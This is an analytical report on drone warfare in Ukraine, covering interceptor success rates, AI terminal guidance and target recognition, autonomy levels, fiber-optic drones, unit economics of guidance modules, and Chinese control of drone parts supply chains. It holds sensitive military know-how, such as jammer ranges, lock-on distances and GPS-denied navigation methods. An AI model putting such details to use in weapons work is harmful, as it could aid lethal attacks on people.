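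The filmmaker and writer Charles Ferguson estimates that a new drone stays useful for two to six months. If he is right, an army building FPVs at Ukraine's 2025 rate of about 250,000 a month could never hold more than 500,000 to 1.5 million up-to-date drones, however many it had built before. Ferguson gives no data for his range, and a design seldom becomes worthless all at once. One of Molloy's interviewees said that ordinary radio FPVs were still relevant because makers had changed their frequencies and electronics. But the pace of new approvals supports Ferguson's estimate. Ukraine approved 413 new drone systems in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026).

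Expensive weapons also become less effective. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports, citing a RUSI study, that the hit rate of GMLRS, an American guided rocket, fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to 8% in 2025. At 8%, Ukraine needs almost nine rockets for every one it needed in 2022.

Long-range drones face heavy losses as well. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 of them against a well-defended site in Russia, about ten usually arrive. They cost between $20,000 and $80,000 each, so every arrival costs between $200,000 and $1.2 million. Drones that are shot down still use up air defenses, an effect that the formula for destroyed targets leaves out. Russia has been firing short-range air-defense missiles faster than it can make them and has had to adapt old naval ones. Likewise, the more important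 purpose of Russia's large Shahed attacks is to exhaust Ukraine's air defenses so that missiles can get through, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025).

### How well interceptors work

Ukraine uses mass-produced interceptor drones to shoot down mass-produced attack drones, but its officials give very different success rates. The National Security and Defense Council claims a rate above 60%. Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, said that interceptors flew 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and brought down more than 1,500 drones, or about 24%, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine boosts drone interception rate by 55%, army chief says* (2026) reports that sorties and kills both rose by nearly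 55% in March, to over 2,300 kills. The success rate therefore hardly changed. The council's figure may leave out sorties in which the interceptor never found its target.

For the same month, March, Fedorov claimed 33,000 drone kills. Levytska (2026), in *Interceptor drones destroyed record 33,000 Russian UAVs in March*, says he included Shaheds, decoys, reconnaissance aircraft and small front-line attack drones. Syrskyi also spoke of various types, but his total is one fourteenth as large. It must leave out many of the army's kills, because Brovdi's forces alone reported destroying 2,128 Russian drones in January, more than Syrskyi reported for the whole country in February.

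Ukraine's forces receive enough interceptors to make Fedorov's number possible. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in 2025, and its forces received twice as many in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025. If 2025 deliveries matched production, they received about 50,000 a month in early 2026. Crews would have to fly nearly all of these to destroy 30,000 drones a month at a 60% success rate. At Syrskyi's 24% rate, the same number of flights would destroy about 12,000.

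The economic case for interceptors holds at either rate, since both are far above the one in twenty that Stings need to be cheaper than the Shaheds they destroy. The case is weaker against small front-line drones, which can cost less than the interceptor. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*, points out that each one might have spotted targets for a larger attack, so shooting it down can save more than its price. But small drones are also too numerous to stop this way. The 24,000 downed in August are equal to only about 4% of the 600,000 or so FPVs a month that Russia reportedly planned to build. Interceptors will also need new designs to keep their current value against long-range attacks, since RUSI reports that Russia now has jet-powered flying bombs that cruise too high for the cheap ones to catch.

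### Holding ground and taking it

Whether all this makes drones decisive depends on what an army wants to do, but they have changed how soldiers survive. *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026) describes two positions that the author's volunteer unit defended near Pokrovsk in January 2025. One was an open 80-meter trench whose location the Russians knew. The first eight men were out of action within a day and the next four within ten minutes. A few hundred meters away, six riflemen in two camouflaged holes held out for ten days against the same assault.

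The contested zone there was one or two kilometers deep at most. By that August it was usually about 15 kilometers across, according to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling 2025), and Ukrainian drones were hunting Russian troops in a belt some 30 kilometers deep. OSW reports that a dozen or so operators with enough drones can hold several kilometers of front that once took dozens of men in trenches. For a country short of soldiers, this may be the greatest benefit of drone production.

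Watling explains that attackers have a harder time because sensors make surprise difficult, precise weapons pick off an attacking force's essential vehicles before it arrives, and drones then cut the supplies of whatever gets through. This slows the attack and gives the defender time to recover. Davis thinks drones don't simply favor defense, because both sides need to gather troops to take or hold ground, and both lose them if they gather too early. In his view, an attacker can still concentrate troops, but only after suppressing the enemy's drones and sensors.

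Recent offensives support Davis up to a point. Russia's fiber-optic drones were one of its main advantages when it drove Ukrainian forces out of the Kursk region in 2025, according to OSW. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine retook ground north of Sloviansk in Operation Vivaldi. It first spent months cutting supplies to the Russian drone operators and jamming crews who were central to the defense, according to Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026). Drones helped the attacker both times. But preparations for Vivaldi had begun in May, and the advance, made mostly by small groups infiltrating, gained 10 to 15 kilometers. Meduza finds no maneuver warfare in it. Watling is more hopeful and sees a growing ability in some Ukrainian formations to combine infantry, vehicles and drones, though so far only in small counterattacks.

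Ukraine's heavy reliance on drones has also created weaknesses. Watling argues that Ukraine used them to make up for missing infantry and other weapons, which gave Russia a simpler problem to solve. Russian soldiers began slipping through the thinly held line in groups of two to five, hiding from thermal cameras behind special sheets, and larger groups followed in bad weather when fewer drones could fly. Russia also copied Ukraine's methods and targeted its drone pilots. Building more drones would not have closed those gaps without more soldiers to hold the ground.

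Drones could still decide the war without restoring movement to the front. By November 2026 Russia was losing more soldiers than it recruited, and Watling expected its forces to shrink for the first year since 2022. Winning by exhaustion would depend partly on Russia's choices. Ukraine's drones hit some 30,000 soldiers a month because Russia keeps sending them into the contested zone. The same drone output would achieve much less against an enemy that stopped attacking and dug in.

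## How much AI the drones carry

AI on a small drone is used mainly for guidance, and better guidance can raise an army's hit rate as much as better crews can. The hardware for AI guidance may add only about $70 to a drone's price, and it isn't counted in production totals.

### From terminal guidance to swarms

Yaroslav Azhnyuk heads The Fourth Law and sells cameras and guidance modules to more than 200 Ukrainian drone makers. In a 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *The Next War Is Already Here. The West Isn't Ready*, he divides autonomy into five levels: terminal guidance, bombing, detecting targets and deciding to attack them, navigation, and takeoff and landing. Makers don't have to add these in order. For example, in early 2025 Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone could already fly parts of its route by itself, while a human still steered most of its final approaches, according to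 CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government.

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies to the target area, finds a vehicle on the video feed and flips a switch. On The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm then tracks the vehicle and another controls the flight, while a neural network keeps updating the vehicle's outline. The software runs on a small board inside the drone, so the attack can continue after the radio link fails. Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 meters, and a pilot can lock on from 500 meters, outside that range. The module also helps without jamming, because a drone that descends behind a hill or a forest can lose its signal for the last 20 to 60 meters.

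The target-tracking technique isn't very advanced. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares it to the focus tracking on a decent camera. Simple versions follow a patch of pixels and can lose a truck that drives into shadow, so newer versions are designed to recognize the truck itself.

Target recognition software searches the picture and marks possible targets before the pilot chooses one. By early 2025 it could do this from about 1 km away in combat, up from 300 meters, according to CSIS. The pilot can still decide what to attack, but if the software makes that choice, the drone meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without further human intervention after someone activates it.

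Long-range drones also need to navigate without satellite positioning, because Russian jammers cover a strip about 60 km wide along the border. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the software locates the drone by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images. The planned route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defenses.

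In a swarm, drones would exchange information and divide the work among themselves. An operator can rescue one drone that gets into trouble but not a whole swarm, so designers have to plan for lost links, navigation errors and faulty payloads, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

### What Ukraine uses at scale

Terminal guidance is in wide use. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that it arrived at large scale on FPV drones in 2025 and on "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing types that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front, in 2026. One of these, the Hornet, has software that can detect, track and attack targets by itself. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine used that many in about three months. The presence of this software doesn't show how often crews let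 it choose the target. In March 2026, *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (KSE Institute, 2026) still described AI in Ukraine's weapons as mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person approves the important decisions.

Interceptors are further behind. In the *New York Times*, Maria Varenikova (2026) reported dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026. By comparison, Syrskyi reported more than 2,300 interceptor kills in March alone. In June one interceptor automated 95% of an attack on a Shahed, from launch to destruction, according to *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). The defense minister announced this single success himself, which suggests it was still unusual. Azhnyuk told the BBC in late 2025 that thousands of automated interceptors could be in place by the end of 2026 (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*).

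Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews in spring 2026 and found no weapon that combined navigation, detection, target selection and attack without a pilot. Azhnyuk said in May that such missions were "happening as we speak". Both accounts could be accurate if he meant a few isolated flights. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelensky has since warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

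Swarms have made the least progress. Azhnyuk called them "totally overhyped", according to Malay Mail (2026). He sells guidance for single drones, so he has some reason to play swarms down, but Bondar also found only small experiments. Another developer's system can send several drones to an area without a pilot, but pilots then take over or operators choose the targets.

### The share of drones with AI guidance

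In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of a total of nearly 2 million. There is no comparable figure for 2026, and descriptions conflict. Kyiv Independent called last-mile targeting "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones in autumn 2025. But in March 2026 Major Maksym Gromov, whose unit flies The Fourth Law's drones, said it would transform the battlefield if even half of the drones Ukraine buys had terminal guidance. *Ukraine's autonomous weapons makers push for industrial scale* (Luke Smith, 2026) reported the remark from an event organized by Azhnyuk's companies, where a speaker had good reason to stress the shortage. Still, Gromov would probably not have said this if most drones already had terminal guidance.

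The share of Ukraine's drones that are AI-guided has very probably grown many times over since 2024. Ukraine used as many Hornets in three months of 2026 as it ordered AI-guided drones of all kinds in 2024. But at that rate it would use only about 40,000 Hornets a year, equal to 0.5% of an annual output of 8 million FPVs. The overall share therefore depends almost entirely on how many FPVs have guidance modules. The evidence supports only a rough estimate for early 2026, well above 0.5% and probably below half.

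The term "AI" is also used loosely. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* points out that people often lump narrow functions such as target locking with much more advanced AI. Syrskyi said in 2025 that virtually all of Ukraine's technological weapons had "elements of artificial intelligence", a description broad enough to cover both. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI, since it helps a company stand out to buyers.

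Russia's share is even harder to estimate. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still choose the target, but their drones can increasingly pursue it on their own. She thinks Ukraine is ahead in organizing the data used to train AI. Russia has been quicker to mass-produce designs that work, as it was with fiber-optic drones, so a Ukrainian lead in software might not last long.

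### What the 70–80% figure rests on

The most quoted evidence for AI guidance is Bondar's finding that it raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, and several people from different military organizations and companies agreed with the figures. She cites no trial or count of flights to support them, and some of the people she interviewed sell the systems.

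The gain from AI depends on the pilot's skill. Bondar summarizes it as three to four times, which is correct for a pilot who succeeds 20% of the time without AI. A pilot who starts at 10% would improve at least sevenfold. But she also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time without AI, so reaching 70 to 80% with it would improve their success rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Success here means landing within a "reasonable radius", so a drone may hit a tank without hitting the part that would destroy it.

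Gromov has since reported that his unit launched 608 of The Fourth Law's Lupynis drones over five months and that 436 of them, almost 72%, hit their targets. Of the hits, 284 were on moving vehicles and people, which are harder to hit. Azhnyuk says the unit's hit rate was previously 20%, and that the guidance also extended the depth of the zone it could cover from 3 km to 10 km. With 608 launches, chance alone could shift the 72% rate by only about four percentage points either way.

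The comparison with the earlier 20% is weaker. Gromov's unit didn't report flying unguided drones in the same weeks against the same targets, and at four launches a day it may have been able to pick good conditions. By Jajcay's records, his team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to 68% if the flights it lost to jamming and other signals had succeeded as often as the rest. A module that helps only over the last 500 meters could not have prevented all of those losses, so to reach 72% it would also have had to correct many of the pilots' own errors, unless Gromov's count includes drones that hit but didn't explode. A large gain for ordinary crews is believable, but nobody has shown that a fivefold gain is typical.

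### What a guidance module is worth

Suppose adding a $300 module to a $500 drone raises the share of drones that reach their target from 15% to 75%, the midpoints of Bondar's two ranges. The cost per drone that reaches its target is the price of a drone divided by that share.

| Drone | Price | Share that arrive | Arrivals per 1,000 | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | $500 | 15% | 150 | $3,333 |
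| With a $300 module | $800 | 75% | 750 | $1,067 |
| With a $70 module | $570 | 75% | 750 | $760 |

An army would need 5,000 unguided drones, costing $2.5 million, to match 1,000 guided ones costing $800,000, so the guided drones cost about a third as much per arrival. They would also save 4,000 flights, or about 1,000 hours of crew time at the 15 minutes per sortie that Jajcay reported. The $300 module price is on the high side, since CSIS puts The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100 and Kyiv Independent puts it at roughly $70.

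A module is worth buying if it raises the hit rate by a larger factor than it raises the drone's price. If its only benefit were protecting Jajcay's team from Russian jamming, it would raise the team's hit rate from 43% to 62% and be worth buying for up to about $220. A $70 module is well below that limit, but a $300 one is above it. So only the case for expensive guidance depends on accepting the makers' figures.

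### Small computers, cheap cameras and decoys

A drone under heavy jamming can't rely on a distant data center, so its software has to run on board. Most developers use a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, according to Euromaidan Press. A more powerful board weighs more and uses more electricity, so the drone carries less explosive and has a shorter range, and the board is usually destroyed on impact. Recognition also becomes unreliable when the target covers only a few pixels, and better cameras are also expensive.

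By 2024 Ukraine had 228 years' worth of footage for training AI, according to Forces News. But most of it comes from cheap analog cameras, and people have to find and label the useful parts. Bondar told Kyiv Independent that the resulting software can tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. An army could send a drone with such software to hunt for vehicles deep in enemy territory, but using it to hunt for soldiers along a front line where small groups from both sides mix would endanger the army's own troops.

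An opponent can also change what the camera records. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, Russia repainted aircraft and covered them with tires so they would no longer match stored images. Weather can also interfere with the software. In one Ukrainian test, light rain blurred an attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and found its target.

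An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI regularly missed targets that good pilots could spot. Merlin Hipp, who runs the German company Lancelot Systems, says his software identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty, and he expects its next version to match the best pilots. But software's confidence in its labels is different from the share of labels that are correct, which only tests against known targets can measure.

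### Why armies still need pilots

Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, but this doesn't replace the two to three months it takes to train an FPV pilot. With terminal guidance alone, a pilot still has to fly the drone up to 30 km and find the target. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 new pilots in 2025, the same year AI guidance became common on its FPVs, so the software had not removed the need for pilots. Even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain it, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (The Economist, 2026).

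Azhnyuk expects full autonomy to change this. He estimates that it would make an FPV drone 10,000 times more capable, because 100 times as many people could use it, ten times as many missions would succeed, and a drone that dropped bombs and returned would be ten times as useful. But a unit that already succeeds 20% of the time can improve its success rate at most fivefold, and more operators don't help an army that is short of drones. He is right, though, that if a soldier could mark an area on a phone and leave the rest to the drone, a shortage of trained crews would no longer limit how much of its output a country could use.

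### Fiber-optic cable as an alternative

The main alternative to AI guidance is a fiber-optic cable, which protects the drone's link from jamming for the whole flight, while terminal guidance helps only after the pilot has found the target. With cable, the pilot also keeps the video feed until impact and can aim for a tank's weak spot, which a guidance module may miss. An army can adopt cable without collecting training data or writing recognition software.

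Azhnyuk thinks Ukraine had mostly caught up with Russia in using fiber-optic drones by early 2026. Ukraine approved 650 drone models between January and September, and 231 of them were fiber-optic, though this counts models rather than individual drones (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems*, 2026). Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fiber-optic types have risen from about a fifth of the drones in use in Ukraine's National Guard to 70%. The Atlantic Council says Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and the Chinese army are reportedly adopting them too.

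Cable has serious drawbacks. Azhnyuk says that 20 km of it adds about three kilograms, so the drone must be larger and can carry only one or two kilograms of explosives. He puts the practical limit at about 30 km, while ordinary FPVs often hit targets 30 to 40 km away. The cable also tears easily. Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers reports that a commander in Ukraine's Azov unit nonetheless gave these drones a 50% chance of hitting their targets.

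The price of fiber rose from about $4 to $32 per kilometer within a few months in early 2026, which Azhnyuk attributes to demand from AI data centers. At the new price, 20 km of fiber costs $640, more than an ordinary FPV drone and about nine times as much as a $70 guidance module. If a $500 drone with 20 km of fiber hits half the time, each hit costs $2,280, not counting the cost of a larger airframe. The same drone with a $70 module and Gromov's hit rate would cost about $800 per hit.

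Azhnyuk sells the competing product, and the two hit rates come from different units. But if his prices and Gromov's results were typical, the National Guard would have little reason to rely so heavily on cable. Perhaps it can't get enough good modules, or jamming stops too many radio drones before their pilots can lock on. Either explanation suggests that AI guidance is less useful to ordinary units than the best results imply.

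Responsible Statecraft argues that this return to wires casts doubt on plans for AI-driven forces because such forces need secure communications. That is a reasonable objection to weapons that depend on constant contact with a headquarters, but it doesn't apply well to terminal guidance, which makers developed for when contact fails. Cable and AI can also work together. If software flew fiber-optic drones, one operator could supervise many at once.

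### Equal counts with unequal autonomy

Two hypothetical countries each build a million FPV drones a year. One puts AI guidance on 0.5% of them, as Ukraine did in 2024, and the other on half, as Gromov would like. At the success rates in the worked example, 153,000 of the first country's drones would reach their targets, compared with 450,000 of the second's. With the smaller gain estimated for Jajcay's team, from 43% to 62%, the figures would be about 431,000 and 525,000. Countries with equal production could therefore differ by anything from about 20% to a factor of three in how many drones reach their targets, even if their crews and the enemy defenses they faced were the same.

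The gap can also change without any change in production. If drones already have a suitable camera and chip, their owner can improve them with a software update. A new kind of jammer or decoy can make existing software less useful. Counting the guidance modules delivered to front-line units would measure military AI better than counting drones, but it would still give a simple pixel tracker the same weight as software that finds its own targets.

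## Who controls the parts

A production count doesn't show where a drone's parts come from. *Building the Arsenal*, a study by the Kyiv think tank Snake Island Institute, which polled 30 manufacturers, reports that 97% of the drones Ukraine imported in 2022 came from China, while Ukrainian firms built only 3,000 to 5,000 that year. Catarina Buchatskiy, the institute's director of analytics, said in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* that Ukrainian firms were assembling about 99% of the country's drones by early 2026. By then, Ukraine had mostly replaced its imports of Chinese drones with imports of Chinese parts.

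Many of the parts that Ukraine counts as its own also depend on imports. Ukrainian companies make frames, flight controllers, radios and motors, but the institute found that much of this work is assembling foreign pieces. A Ukrainian motor, for example, may contain Chinese magnets. No Ukrainian factory makes the tiny electronic components for circuit boards, and none makes motor magnets, carbon fiber or optical fiber on an industrial scale.

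Trade figures probably understate this dependence, because much of Ukraine's supply presumably arrives through other countries. Buchatskiy says Ukraine imports tens of millions of dollars' worth of components from China a year. Even $90 million would come to less than $25 for each of the 4 million drones Ukraine built in 2025, which wouldn't pay for the flight electronics. By comparison, one Russian company, Rustakt, imported nearly $294 million of Chinese goods in 20 months, including more than $83 million of electric motors, according to Euromaidan Press' *WSJ* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

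Russia's production figures need the same correction. Kohanets reports that Ukrainian military intelligence examined wreckage and found that 60 to 65% of the components in Russian drones were Chinese. NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, concludes that Russia's plans for mass production can't work without China's supplier network. In 2024 Russia bought more than 3.3 million motors from one company in Shenzhen, according to UNITED24 Media. At four motors per drone, that is enough for about 825,000 quadcopters, or about 59% of the 1.4 million drones Putin claimed for that year.

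### What the market shares count

Estimates of China's share of the drone market run from about 70% to over 90%, mainly because they count different things. *Drones* (Tollast 2025), a study for RUSI, gives about 80% for multirotor drones (those with several propellers), including components. CEPA, an American think tank, puts China's share of the global drone market at 80 to 90%. *As China Builds Up Drone Capability, Taiwan & U.S. Struggle* (Margaronis and Policarpo 2026) quotes separate figures for DJI and for all Chinese firms.

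| Share | Whose share | Of which market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 70% | DJI | Global | Margaronis and Policarpo |
| About 80% | China | Multirotor drones and their components, global | Tollast |
| Over 80% | China | Global | Steckler |
| 80–90% | China | Global | CEPA |
| Nearly 90% | Chinese firms | Commercial drones | Margaronis and Policarpo |
| 90% | China | Commercial drones, United States only | Steckler |
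| About 90% | DJI | Small commercial drones, global | Miller and colleagues |

Most of these figures are compatible. If DJI has 70% of the market and other Chinese firms have 10 to 20%, China's total is 80 to 90%. The last row doesn't fit, because a 90% share for DJI alone would put China's total above 90%. That estimate may cover a narrower category of drone, or it may be the share of all Chinese firms, wrongly attributed to DJI.

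These market shares mostly cover civilian sales and don't measure how many military drones China makes. An FPV drone that a Ukrainian company assembles from Chinese parts counts as Ukrainian in a production total and probably doesn't appear in most of these shares. For the same reason, a fall in Chinese exports of complete drones would be weak evidence that other countries had become less dependent on China. Ukraine nearly stopped importing complete drones while its need for Chinese parts grew.

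### Inside a small drone

An FPV drone usually has four electric motors, which need strong magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. China makes about 90% of the world's supply of them, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. Each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet, so a country building 10 million quadcopters a year would need 200 to 600 tonnes. Tollast and the drone expert Michael Dewhirst estimate that the drones Ukraine and NATO have announced plans to buy could require 576 tonnes a year by 2027. European producers expected to make about 2,000 tonnes in 2025, and carmakers were to get the first deliveries.

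That amount is small by civilian standards. One wind turbine can contain several hundred kilograms of these magnets, enough for at least 5,000 small drones. In wartime, a government could probably get enough magnets by giving drones priority over cars and turbines, though American plants were expected to cover only about 10% of American demand in 2025.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, says in Latent Space's *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones* that there are plenty of rare earths outside China but not the capacity to refine them. Buchatskiy describes magnets as mainly a question of which countries have the ore. CSIS's account supports Azhnyuk, since it attributes China's position to the pollution and capital costs that drove magnet finishing out of other countries two decades ago. New refineries could therefore reduce dependence on China, but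 they would take years to build.

Ukrainian manufacturers also found that a finished Chinese motor can cost less than the magnets they would need to make one, so a Ukrainian company that buys its magnets from China would lose money by matching the Chinese price. Buchatskiy believes China sets prices this way to discourage others from learning to make components. The scale of China's factories could also explain the cheap motors, and its tighter export controls on raw materials could explain the expensive magnets.

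A hobbyist can build a drone motor. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical motors and testing them at an acceptable cost. He thinks Chinese firms have spent 30 years getting better at this.

Batteries depend on refining too. China processes about two thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of the graphite material for battery anodes, according to CSIS. CEPA cites analysts who think the United States would need at least five years to build enough capacity to meet military demand for lithium iron phosphate batteries, a common type.

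The flight controller is a small circuit board that turns the pilot's commands into instructions for the motors. A Chinese brand, SpeedyBee, dominated the Ukrainian market until local firms began assembling their own boards, some of them close copies. Many of these boards use a processor from STMicroelectronics, a European company that recently expanded production in China to keep its costs competitive. Buyers often can't tell where a chip was made. In a 2024 American survey of 200 companies, 44% could not determine whether their products contained chips from Chinese plants.

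Ordinary cameras are easier to replace because Japan's Sony makes suitable image sensors. Thermal cameras, which drones need at night, are harder to replace because their lenses use germanium, and China dominates the supply and has restricted exports. Ukraine's home-built Kurbas-256 thermal camera has 256 × 192 pixels, 15% as many as the 640 × 512 that specialists consider the minimum for good quality. Azhnyuk, whose company sells thermal cameras, calls them a major choke point, and Tollast's interviews support his view.

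Radios are a relative strength for the United States. War on the Rocks' *Mapping America's Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (2026) counts 17 American makers of antennas and data links that meet at least one of three supply-chain standards. The chips inside can still be a problem, since video-transmission chips cost Taiwanese firms up to ten times as much as the ones DJI designs and Chinese suppliers make.

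| Stage | Item | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Refined minerals | Neodymium | About 90% of production |
| Refined minerals | Lithium | About two thirds of processing |
| Refined minerals | Graphite for batteries | Over 70% |
| Components | Motor magnets | About 90% |
| Components | Flight controllers | Long the main supplier to Ukraine; no reliable global share |
| Components | Thermal camera lenses | Most of them, according to one of Tollast's interviewees |
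| Finished drones | Civilian drones | 80–90% of sales |

China's share is about as high for magnets and neodymium as for finished drones. A country that moves final assembly home therefore ends its most visible dependence on China, but most of its other dependence remains.

### How China has used its position

In 2024 China cut off battery supplies to Skydio, an American maker of small drones, over the company's cooperation with Taiwan, according to CEPA. Skydio had to ration batteries. It has since apparently stabilized its supplies and committed $3.5 billion to American drone manufacturing over five years. But Skydio recovered in peacetime, when other suppliers could still sell to it. An embargo on every American drone maker at once would be much harder to get around, because they would all compete for the same few alternative suppliers.

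Ukraine has faced restrictions for longer. DJI suspended direct sales to both Ukraine and Russia in April 2022, and by the middle of that year the price Ukrainian volunteers paid for a Mavic 3, a popular reconnaissance quadcopter, had risen from about $2,600 to $2,900. China's later export controls formally apply to both countries, but the trade has favored Russia. In one six-month period, China shipped $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia, 72 times the value of Ukraine's direct purchases. Tollast dates these shipments to 2024, but the newspaper article he cites appeared in September 2023, so the figure probably covers the first half of 2023.

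The gap in fiber-optic cable is even wider. Euromaidan Press cites a Washington Post report that China sent Ukraine 72 miles of cable and Russia 328,000 miles. The Russian shipments would supply about 26,000 drones with 20 km of cable each. Ukraine uses far more than 72 miles, so most of its cable must come by other routes, and direct trade figures exaggerate Russia's advantage in cable that reaches the front.

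Unlike Ukraine, Russia can also buy production lines from China. Its companies have bought entire lines and moved them to Russia, according to DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), an account of a Financial Times investigation. Buchatskiy says that Ukrainian firms sometimes can't order a component for up to a year while the Russians relocate part of a line. She worries that Russia will depend much less on Chinese know-how within a few years. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production* cites an assessment that Russia still only assembles many of the drones it calls domestic.

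The controls raised costs, with some component prices tripling by early 2024, but Ukraine's drone output still rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. Hundreds of small buyers can work through shell companies, and when one supplier has to close, another opens under a new name. These workarounds are less effective for finished Mavic drones, which Ukraine's government can't buy in bulk. Buchatskiy says the resulting shortage leaves parts of the front unwatched and leads to deaths.

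By one estimate, 30 to 40% of Ukrainian manufacturers don't regard China as a threat, because no other country except Russia buys Chinese parts in such quantities. That judgment may be sound while China sells to both sides, but it would be a poor guide to a war in which China was fighting.

China widened its controls in October 2025 with sweeping restrictions on exports involving rare earths, according to FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025). The next month it suspended much of the package for a year under a trade truce with the United States. The suspension keeps parts flowing, but manufacturers cannot safely plan factories around supplies that depend on the next round of talks. Drone makers can also lose access to parts because of a dispute unrelated to drones.

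### The cost of doing without China

One drone manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons, but other prices suggest a much smaller gap. In 2025, a flight controller and speed controller that met the American rules cost about $180 together, while a similar Chinese set cost $70. Experts told Tollast that magnets and some other components can cost up to ten times as much when they come from outside China. By Steckler's figures, American workers earn about ten times as much as comparable Ukrainian ones. If neither parts nor labor cost more than ten times as much, the whole drone shouldn't cost a hundred times as much, unless the factory makes so few that fixed costs make up most of the price.

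The prices of complete drones also support a lower figure. In its 2026 budget request, the US Army priced a set of six FPV drones, with a ground controller and goggles, at $34,846. That is about $5,800 per drone, or 12 times the price of a $500 Ukrainian one, but it includes equipment that the Ukrainian price does not. In 2022 the Golden Eagle, an American quadcopter with a thermal camera, cost about three times as much as a comparable DJI model. The maker may have been thinking of weapons such as the American Switchblade, which costs around $100,000, but that is a different design, not an FPV drone with more expensive parts. A multiple between three and twelve fits the evidence better than a hundred.

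Even if drones cost only ten times as much, an army with $500 million could buy 100,000 at $5,000 each, instead of a million at $500. To get the same number of hits, it would need to raise its hit rate tenfold, which is impossible for crews that already hit their targets more than 10% of the time.

American suppliers exist for every major part. War on the Rocks counts about 36 American firms that make airframes, 16 that make motors or rotors, 16 that make cameras and sensors, and roughly 10 that make drone batteries. These counts show where competition is thin but not how much the firms can produce, and many of the firms certify their own compliance. CEPA finds that even drones on the Pentagon's approved list rely on Chinese sensors, motors and circuit-board assembly. The government had closed a loophole for motors by June 2026, which may reduce that dependence.

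Feldmann and Keselman (2025), in *Factories First*, are more optimistic. They think American firms could build a motor without foreign parts for about $30 within a year, if the government invested and placed orders. Four such motors would cost about $120, which is affordable for a $500 drone. They are less confident about circuit boards, since America's share of world production has fallen from 30% to about 4%.

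Ukraine has made the most progress with flight controllers, which it assembles at home or buys from Taiwan. It also buys more sensors and electronics from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan than it used to. Batteries and motors have been harder, partly because much of Ukraine's mineral wealth lies under Russian occupation. Buchatskiy doesn't expect the government to invest heavily in refining during the war, because money spent on a plant that opens in several years can't buy drones for the front now.

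Western restrictions have also slowed Ukraine's move away from Chinese parts. American export licenses typically took 40 to 45 days in 2022, and several Western defense companies blocked access to their websites from Ukraine. Buchatskiy says France refused to sell one company a component because of a classified glue. Ukraine therefore depends on China partly because Chinese suppliers were easier to buy from than suppliers in friendly countries.

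The number of drones a country could build if China stopped selling it parts would be a better indicator than total output. Nobody can calculate this for Ukraine yet. Militarnyi quotes an industry complaint that there are no figures for the capacity of Ukrainian component makers. The number would matter more for the United States than for Ukraine. Ukraine can keep using Chinese parts as long as China tolerates it, but an American plan for a war with China has to assume that the supply will end.

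### What China still needs from others

Drone makers also depend on Western parts. Both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Jetson computers, which are made by the American firm Nvidia and can run AI on board, and Russia gets them through gray-market dealers, according to Steckler. Kohanets reports that American and Swiss parts are the second and third most common in Russian drones. CSIS adds that a handful of Western plants make the specialized semiconductors for some radio amplifiers and infrared detectors.

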